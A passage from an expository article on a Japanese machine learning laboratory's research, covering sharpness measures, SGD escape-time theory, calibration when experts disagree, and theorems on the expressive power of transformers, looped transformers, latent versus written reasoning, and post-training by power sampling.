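A separate variance for every weight would make the bound little better than counting parameters. One variance per layer is too few, because units within a layer can be rescaled differently. In an example with two units, Tsuzuku and colleagues scaled one unit up and the other down. This raised the overall size of the first layer's weights from about 5.5 to 50 and the second's from 13.2 to 78.1, again without changing the function. They therefore gave each row and each column of a weight matrix its own factor and set each weight's variance to the product of its row and column factors. Normalized sharpness is the lowest total penalty that these factors allow.

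Tsuzuku and colleagues tested normalized sharpness on four combinations of network and image collection, training each 100 times with anywhere from none to all of the labels replaced by random ones. A network can memorise random labels but cannot generalise from them, so a good measure should rise with the gap between training and test accuracy. For the largest network, the correlation with this gap was 0.91 for normalized sharpness and 0.71 for plain curvature. Plain curvature was also measured with a different loss function, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledged another weakness, which is that they used Gaussian distributions for the weights, while the regions of good weights have more complicated shapes.

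Random labels are also an easy test. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined more ordinary training, mostly of transformers, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation, even when using measures unaffected by rescaling. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper minima did better on data unlike the training set. The most prominent of these measures was adaptive sharpness, which was introduced after normalized sharpness, so the results count against the general approach more than against normalized sharpness in particular.

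### How quickly training leaves a sharp minimum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard training method, calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The choice of batch adds noise, which can move the parameters from one minimum to another. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculated how long this takes by adapting the Kramers escape problem from physics, in which random motion eventually carries a particle out of a valley. Their method relies on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution changes over time. Sato and Nakagawa had used the same equation in 2014 to analyse an algorithm that samples from a posterior by adding noise to gradient descent.

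Near a minimum, the variance of the noise in each direction is roughly the curvature divided by the batch size, B. Sharp valleys therefore have stronger noise than flat ones. The expected escape time is

τ = (2π / |H_b|) × exp[(2BΔL / η) × (s / H_a + (1 − s) / |H_b|)]

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier, η is the learning rate, and H_a and H_b are the curvatures along the escape route at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the pass. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the route.

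Suppose B is 50, η is 0.1, ΔL is 0.04, s is 0.5 and both curvatures have size 5. The exponent is then 40 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 8. For a valley half as sharp, the exponent is 12, so escape takes about 55 times as long (e⁴). If the noise were equally strong everywhere, halving the curvature would make escape take about 1.4 times as long in one dimension. Doubling the batch size raises the exponent for the sharper valley from 8 to 16, so escape takes about 3,000 times as long. Xie and colleagues use this to explain why large-batch training tends to get stuck in sharp minima, and why raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size helps.

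The derivation makes three main assumptions:

- The training error is close to a quadratic curve near the valley floor and the pass.
- The parameters settle into a stable distribution within a valley before they leave it.
- The noise is weak compared with the barrier. As a rule of thumb, ΔL should be more than six times ηH/2B, where H is the curvature.

Xie and colleagues considered the last condition mild for the final phase of training and argued that the slow escapes it covers take up most of the computing time.

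They timed escapes on a mathematical test function and on networks with one hidden layer of ten units, repeating each simulation 100 times. Escape rates depended on sharpness, batch size and learning rate as the formula predicts. They did not know where the networks' valleys ended, so they set a boundary 0.05 from each parameter's starting value. The experiments support the formula for small networks, but did not test whether large networks end up in flatter minima or generalise better. The formula uses plain curvature, which rescaling can change. This is consistent, because rescaling also changes the path of SGD, but it leaves open whether the minima SGD tends to reach are flat in the normalized sense.

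Umut Simsekli and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large jumps are much more common than under the Gaussian distribution that Xie and colleagues use. Xie and colleagues replied that the apparent heavy tails came from pooling the noise of different parameters. When they compared the noise across batches instead, it looked Gaussian for batch sizes above 16. Many of their escape experiments used batches of one, where they expected heavier tails, but the formula still fitted.

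In *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020), Meng, Gong and colleagues let the noise vary with the exact position of the parameters. In their model, escape time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the height of the barrier. Xie and colleagues also let the noise vary in their theory, but their proof uses just two noise levels, one near the valley floor and one near the pass. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) presents another alternative to the exponential formula.

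Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, questioned a different step, treating SGD's separate jumps as continuous motion. They found that the continuous theory underestimates the escape rate, while their own formula matched experiments up to a constant factor. Meng and colleagues still concluded that SGD tends to stop at flat minima, so they disagree with Xie and colleagues mainly about how strong that preference is.

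Xie, Sato, Sugiyama and two others later used the diffusion theory to compare SGD with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter. They found that SGD favours flat minima more than Adam does. According to the Issei Sato Machine Learning Lab, the paper was one of 118 chosen for long presentations out of 5,630 submissions to the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning.

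### Calibration when experts disagree

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Among all the images to which it gives a 70% chance of showing a certain type of cell, 70% should show that type. If Z_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k and Y is the label, the condition is

P(Y = k | Z) = Z_k for every class k

Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that predicts the average rate of a disease for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show which patients are more likely to have the disease.

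In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), Mimori, Sasada and colleagues studied what happens when labels are uncertain because experts disagree. The paper came out of Sato's grant on prediction uncertainty and appeared at a conference in 2021. Mimori was at RIKEN, and the other two co-authors, Keiko Sasada and Hirotaka Matsui, were in Kumamoto. Sato listed ThinkCyte among his affiliations.

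Suppose a classifier gives two cell types a 50% chance each on 100 images. Experts might split evenly over every image, so that any two of them disagree half the time, or they might be unanimous on every image, with 50 images of each type. The classifier is calibrated in both cases, but one expert's label settles the class when experts are unanimous and reveals little when they are evenly split. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) cites the study and argues that medical AI should report more than its most likely label.

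Mimori and colleagues proposed a method called α-calibration. It keeps the network's probabilities, f, and adds one number per image, α₀, which an extra part of the network learns from images with labels from several experts. The unknown split of expert opinion then follows a Dirichlet distribution centred on f, the same type of distribution that LDA uses for topic mixtures. The predicted chance that two experts disagree is

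α₀ / (α₀ + 1) × (1 − Σ f_k²)

With two classes at 50% each, this gives 45% when α₀ is 9 and 5% when α₀ is 1/9. α₀ also determines how much one expert's choice changes the class probabilities. After an expert chooses a class, that class's probability rises from 50% to 55% when α₀ is 9 and to 95% when α₀ is 1/9.

Such predictions are hard to test with only a few labels per image. If expert opinion is evenly split and the classifier correctly predicts 50%, two experts will still agree half the time, making the observed share 0% or 100%. The squared error therefore averages 0.125 per class even though the prediction is correct. Mimori and colleagues derived a correction that removes this error on average, provided each image has at least two labels.

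They applied the method to more than 90,000 images of blood cells from 499 patients with myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of blood cell production. The images came from a 2018 study that Sato co-wrote on differences between observers. An average of 5.67 medical technologists had labelled each cell, each choosing one of 22 types. Because expert labels are expensive, Mimori and colleagues trained the network with one label per image and kept the multiple labels for calibration and testing.

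The calibration error for predicted disagreement fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust a network's confidence, raised the error slightly to 0.066 when used alone but lowered it to 0.026 when combined with α-calibration. The best combination reached 0.019.

The benefit of adding one expert's label was less clear. With α-calibration, the label reduced the error in the class probabilities from 0.0435 to 0.0354, but averaging the network's predictions over altered copies of each image gave an error of 0.0378 without any expert label. Mimori and colleagues did not test the two techniques together on this task. Their method also assumes that the experts are equally skilled and label independently. Since it measures agreement with experts, it cannot detect a mistake that they all make.

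## The current laboratory, its students and the theory of transformers

The Issei Sato Machine Learning Lab announced 21 accepted papers between January 2024 and September 2026. Sato wrote 19 of them with a single co-author, who is listed first. Eleven people co-wrote these 19 papers with him. Keitaro Sakamoto and Akiyoshi Tomihari worked on three each, and Naoya Hasegawa, Tokio Kajitsuka, Kevin Xu and Soma Yokoi on two each. Many of the eleven are probably current or former students, but the announcements don't list their positions. According to an English version of the lab's page, Ryoaki Kawase joined as assistant professor in April 2023.

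Twelve of the 21 papers are about transformers or language models. Much of the earlier work continues in the rest. Hasegawa's papers are about recognising rare classes, Zicong Zhu and Yokoi each wrote with Sato on Bayesian methods, and Takeshi Koshizuka works on networks that model physical systems. Jinya Sakurai, Yuki Koyama and Sato used latent variables to reduce bias in image generators without retraining them.

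### The grant on cognitive heuristics

Sato's main current grant, "A Constructive Understanding of Cognitive Heuristics in Deep Learning", runs from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2028. A cognitive heuristic is a mental rule of thumb that saves effort and usually works, such as judging quality by price. Neural networks do something similar in shortcut learning. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network may learn to recognise grass and then miss a cow on a beach.

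NII's keywords for Sato include shortcut learning, bias, large language models and post-training (the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text). The full list covers all his grants, but these four keywords fit this one best.

Four of the five papers explained in detail below acknowledge the grant or appear among its outputs. They mostly address the expressive power of transformers, a more basic question than heuristics. A network design's expressive power is the set of functions it can represent, whether or not training finds them.

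### One layer of attention

A transformer represents each word or word fragment, called a token, as a list of d numbers, and then alternates two operations. For each position, self-attention scores all the tokens, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Only self-attention lets a token's surroundings affect it, so only self-attention can distinguish the "bank" of a river from a "bank" that lends money.

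In *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (2023), Kajitsuka and Sato proved that transformers need only one attention layer to memorise sequences of n tokens. An earlier proof needed 2n layers. They improved on it by analysing softmax itself, the function that turns scores into weights, whereas earlier proofs used softmax to approximate hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest score.

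Their aim was a contextual mapping, which gives each token an identifier that depends on both the token and the set of tokens around it. Their first theorem is that a single hardmax attention layer can never be a contextual mapping, however many attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) it has. Their second is that a single softmax head can be one for any finite set of sequences that meets two conditions:

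- No token occurs twice in the same sequence.
- The tokens' vectors have lengths between two positive limits, and different tokens are more than some distance ε apart.

The head's query and key matrices determine the scores, and its value matrix determines what the head averages. All three need only have rank 1, meaning that each uses only a token's component along a single direction.

The proof depends on the Boltzmann operator, which averages a list of scores using their own softmax weights:

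boltz(a) = (Σ a_k e^(a_k)) / (Σ e^(a_k))

For two sequences with scores (3, 1) and (3, 2), hardmax returns 3 both times, so its output doesn't distinguish them. The Boltzmann operator returns about 2.76 for the first and 2.73 for the second. Different sequences can still produce the same value when their scores are too close together. For example, (3, 2.264) also gives about 2.76. The proof rules this out by scaling the scores until they are far enough apart.

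Once every token has its own identifier, a feed-forward network can attach any label to it. A one-layer transformer can then memorise N sequences with

4(s + d) + d(2nN + d)

parameters, where s is the size of the attention head. Kajitsuka and Sato also proved that one attention layer between two feed-forward networks is a universal approximator. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and every error ε > 0, some network of this type has an average distance from f below ε. The function must be permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Adding information about each token's position removes this restriction.

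The guaranteed gap between identifiers shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the vocabulary size. With a realistic vocabulary, a computer could not distinguish identifiers separated by only this gap, because it rounds numbers.

The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist. To see whether training could find them, Kajitsuka and Sato trained rank-1 transformers to label the words in CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text. The one-layer network reached 98.7% accuracy on its training data after 800 passes. Networks with three and six layers learned much faster. Kajitsuka and Sato conjectured that extra layers mainly speed up learning, but they did not test this further.

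### How few parameters memorisation needs

The parameter count in that result grows in proportion to nN, the total number of tokens. In their next paper, *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024), Kajitsuka and Sato studied the minimum number of parameters needed. They first considered next-token prediction, where the network has to produce one label for each sequence, and found that the minimum is about √N, almost regardless of sequence length.

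In symbols, Õ(√N) parameters are enough and Ω(√N) are necessary. The first expression means growth no faster than √N apart from logarithmic factors, and the second means growth at least as fast as √N. The upper bound makes the following assumptions:

- Token vectors have length at most r, and different tokens are at least δ apart.
- If two sequences contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token, they have the same label.
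- The sequence length, the number of possible labels and the ratio r/δ grow no faster than a fixed power of N.
- The vector dimension d is itself no larger than about √N.

In their network, a deep feed-forward network turns each token into a number, and a single attention layer averages these numbers. The average identifies the sequence, and a second feed-forward network uses it to look up the label. Telling N sequences apart takes at most N distinct tokens, so the first network can give every other token the value zero and stay small.

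Hardmax attention can do plain averaging too, by giving every token the same score. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which was about attention applied to the original tokens, with no feed-forward network before it.

A million labels can fit in roughly a thousand parameters because each parameter is a very long number. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million yes-or-no labels need about 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, or a million bits in total, with no compression. Practical language models usually store parameters in 16 bits or fewer, so the square root of the number of labels doesn't predict how many parameters a real model needs.

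If every token in every sequence needs its own label, Õ(√(nN)) parameters are enough. For a million sequences of 100 tokens, that is about 10,000 parameters instead of 1,000. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this is close to the minimum for hardmax attention, and left open whether softmax attention could use fewer. Since one attention layer can identify the sequences with √N parameters, they concluded that the feed-forward layers need the extra parameters to attach all the labels.

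They also concluded that if averaging is enough for memorisation, the benefits of real attention probably lie in how easily a network trains and how well it generalises, neither of which their theorems cover.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer repeatedly feeds a layer's output back into the same layer, so it can do more computation without more parameters. *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (Xu and Sato, 2024), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, shows how the model's error falls as the number of loops rises.

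Their theorem covers continuous, permutation-equivariant functions on sequences of n tokens, where each token is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. If r is greater than n, some looped transformer has an error of at most

(nd)^(1/p) × [ω_tok(δ√d) + ω_cont(δ√(nd))] + ω(δ√(nd)) + two further terms

with δ = ((r − n)/2)^(−1/((n+1)d + 1))

Here p determines how the error is averaged. Each ω measures how sharply the target function can change. ω(δ) is the largest change in the whole output when the whole input moves by at most δ. ω_tok is the largest change in one token's output when only that token moves, and ω_cont is the largest change when only its context moves. The other two terms account for repeated tokens and a limit on the size of the weights.

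The number of parameters depends only on d. More loops make δ smaller, and with unlimited numerical precision the error can be made arbitrarily small, but it falls extremely slowly. For ten tokens of five numbers each, the exponent is −1/56, so halving δ takes about 2⁵⁶, or 7 × 10¹⁶, times as many loops. The theorem shows that looped transformers are universal approximators, but it can't be used to estimate how many loops a practical task needs.

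Its more useful result identifies the source of the two additional terms, ω_tok and ω_cont. In the proof, the network steps through a list of possible outputs, one per loop. Because it uses the same weights in every loop, it can't match each step exactly, and its error can be as large as the biggest jump between neighbouring outputs. Xu and Sato proved that multiplying the feed-forward layer's output by a different set of numbers in each loop removes this error. To avoid storing a separate set for every loop, they had a small network generate the numbers from the loop index, a method they call timestep encoding.

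The table shows test accuracy in per cent on four tasks. The goal in Countdown is to make a target number from four given numbers, and edit distance is the minimum cost of turning one string into another. The standard transformer had 6 layers on the first two tasks and 12 on the others, while the looped transformers ran for 32 and 100 loops.

| Task | Standard | Looped | Looped with timestep encoding |
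|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Countdown | 53.8 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| Longest common subsequence, length 100 | 39.8 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Edit distance, length 60 | 41.4 | 47.7 | 88.3 |

Looping accounted for most of the improvement on the first three tasks, and timestep encoding for most of it on the fourth. At lower loop counts, the encoding sometimes made results slightly worse, as on Sudoku with 16 loops, where accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.0%. On Wikipedia text, the looped transformer had about the same perplexity as a standard one (20.6 and 20.5), and adding the encoding lowered the looped transformer's perplexity to 19.6. The theorem doesn't cover how training finds good weights, and Xu and Sato named training stability as a problem for later work.

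### Written and hidden reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. Latent thought instead keeps the intermediate results as lists of numbers inside the network. Two ways to do this are looped transformers and Coconut, which feeds the network's last internal state back in where the next word would go. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares what the two approaches can compute.

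Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, but only three rounds if all the additions in a round happen at once. Xu and Sato proved that chain of thought can do such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations, here seven. Latent thought needs a number of loops proportional to the number of rounds, here three, but its network has to be larger to hold all the results of a round at the same time.

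They then turned this into a statement about classes of problems. TC^k is the set of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n and a depth proportional to at most (log n)^k. With polynomial width and numbers of about log n bits, Xu and Sato showed that

- latent thought with (log n)^k loops solves exactly the problems in TC^k
- chain of thought with (log n)^k steps solves only problems in TC^(k−1)

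The second result builds on an earlier proof that log n written steps do not let a model solve problems outside TC⁰. If TC^(k−1) is strictly smaller than TC^k, latent thought can therefore solve problems that chain of thought cannot solve in the same number of steps. Xu and Sato do not prove that these classes differ, but this is a standard assumption. They also allow a different network for every input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

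A loop recomputes the whole sequence, so it requires more arithmetic than one written step. Xu and Sato argue that the two take about as long on modern hardware, where memory access takes up much of a written step's time.

Chain of thought has an advantage of its own in approximate counting. Some problems ask how many solutions satisfy a set of conditions, and exact answers are often out of reach. A fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) gives an estimate that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

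(1 − ε) × true count ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count

in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The deterministic equivalent, which uses no random choices, is an FPTAS. A model that samples its written steps makes random choices as it goes, so it can run an FPRAS. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, is deterministic until it produces an output. They proved that chain of thought with polynomially many steps can therefore approximate some counts, and sample from some distributions, that latent thought cannot.

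This result assumes that some self-reducible counting problems, in which fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, have an FPRAS but no FPTAS. Xu and Sato point to one for which nobody knew an FPTAS, but the assumption is more doubtful than the one about circuits. Most complexity theorists expect that efficient randomised algorithms have efficient deterministic counterparts, a conjecture known as P = BPP. A slightly stronger form of the conjecture would turn every FPRAS into an FPTAS, because a deterministic algorithm could test whether the count is clearly above or below a threshold and approximate it by repeatedly halving the range. If that form is true, the assumption is false and the proof no longer separates the two approaches. Even if the assumption holds, the advantage comes from random sampling and has little to do with writing in words.

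In experiments, looped transformers needed fewer iterations than chain of thought on tasks that allow parallel work. They evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after 4 loops, while chain of thought reached 82.5% after 64 steps. On edit distance, they reached 90.7% after 8 loops, compared with 94.8% for chain of thought after 64 steps. Chain of thought came closer to sampling valid colourings of a graph evenly. Xu and Sato left Coconut out because looped transformers were easier to train. They trained chain of thought on the steps of known algorithms, so the experiments don't show which approach would learn better from ordinary text.

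Xu and Sato wrote in both papers' impact statements that the work could have many consequences for society, but that they felt no need to highlight any.

### Sharpening a model with its own probabilities

All three of the laboratory's papers at the 2026 NeurIPS conference concern language models, and at least two of them deal with post-training. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, studied a way to improve a model's answers without outside feedback. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, the power distribution is

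π_α(y | x) = π(y | x)^α / Σ π(y′ | x)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers and α is greater than 1. Raising the probabilities to a power favours answers that the model already considers likely. With α = 2, answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

Lowering the temperature needs less computation and applies the same power to the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with A, which has probability 0.6 and leads to six equally likely endings, or with B, which has probability 0.4 and leads to just one. At α = 2, lowering the temperature gives A a 69% chance. The power distribution gives it only 27%, because each complete answer starting with A has a probability of just 0.1. Tomihari and Sato proved that the gap between the two methods depends on how widely the possible endings spread. No method based only on the next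 token can eliminate this gap in general.

They also connected the power distribution to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to earn a reward. The usual objective is the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. The best policy under this objective is proportional to π × e^(reward/β). If the reward is log π, the model's own confidence in its answer, this expression becomes π^(1 + 1/β), which is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. For example, a β of 1/3 corresponds to an α of 4.

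Sampling from the power distribution is slow, so Tomihari and Sato do it once, store the answers and train the model to imitate them. They call this power self-distillation. It reverses the direction of the KL divergence in the objective, which keeps the target the same but lets the model learn from stored examples.

Tomihari and Sato proved that, as α increases, the answers' average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log π. Sharpening therefore raises average quality when the model's likelier answers tend to be correct and lowers it when they tend to be wrong. As a check, the two researchers also tested a random network, which scored zero with or without power sampling.

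The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The experiment used α = 4, and the distilled model had learned from answers to 500 other problems.

| Model | Sampling method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 50.8 |
| Original | Low temperature | 68.3 |
| Original | Power | 71.4 |
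| Distilled | Standard | 64.3 |
| Distilled | Low temperature | 72.2 |

The distilled model matches power sampling with much less computation per answer, since its lead of 0.8 points is within the variation between runs. Lowering the temperature of the original model already gives 17.5 of the 20.6 points that power sampling adds, so the theoretical difference between these two methods has a fairly small effect here. Tomihari and Sato tested no larger model, and they could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test problems in training.

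Kensuke Sasaki and Sato examine a different kind of post-training in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Each pair's influence on training is σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model already favours the preferred answer and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The influence is 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.02 at a margin of 4, so training concentrates on pairs that the model has not yet learned to rank. Sasaki and Sato relate the method to weight disentanglement, a condition under which changes to a network's weights for separate tasks can be added without interfering. The third paper, by Yokoi and Sato, is on the theory of evolution strategies for large language models.
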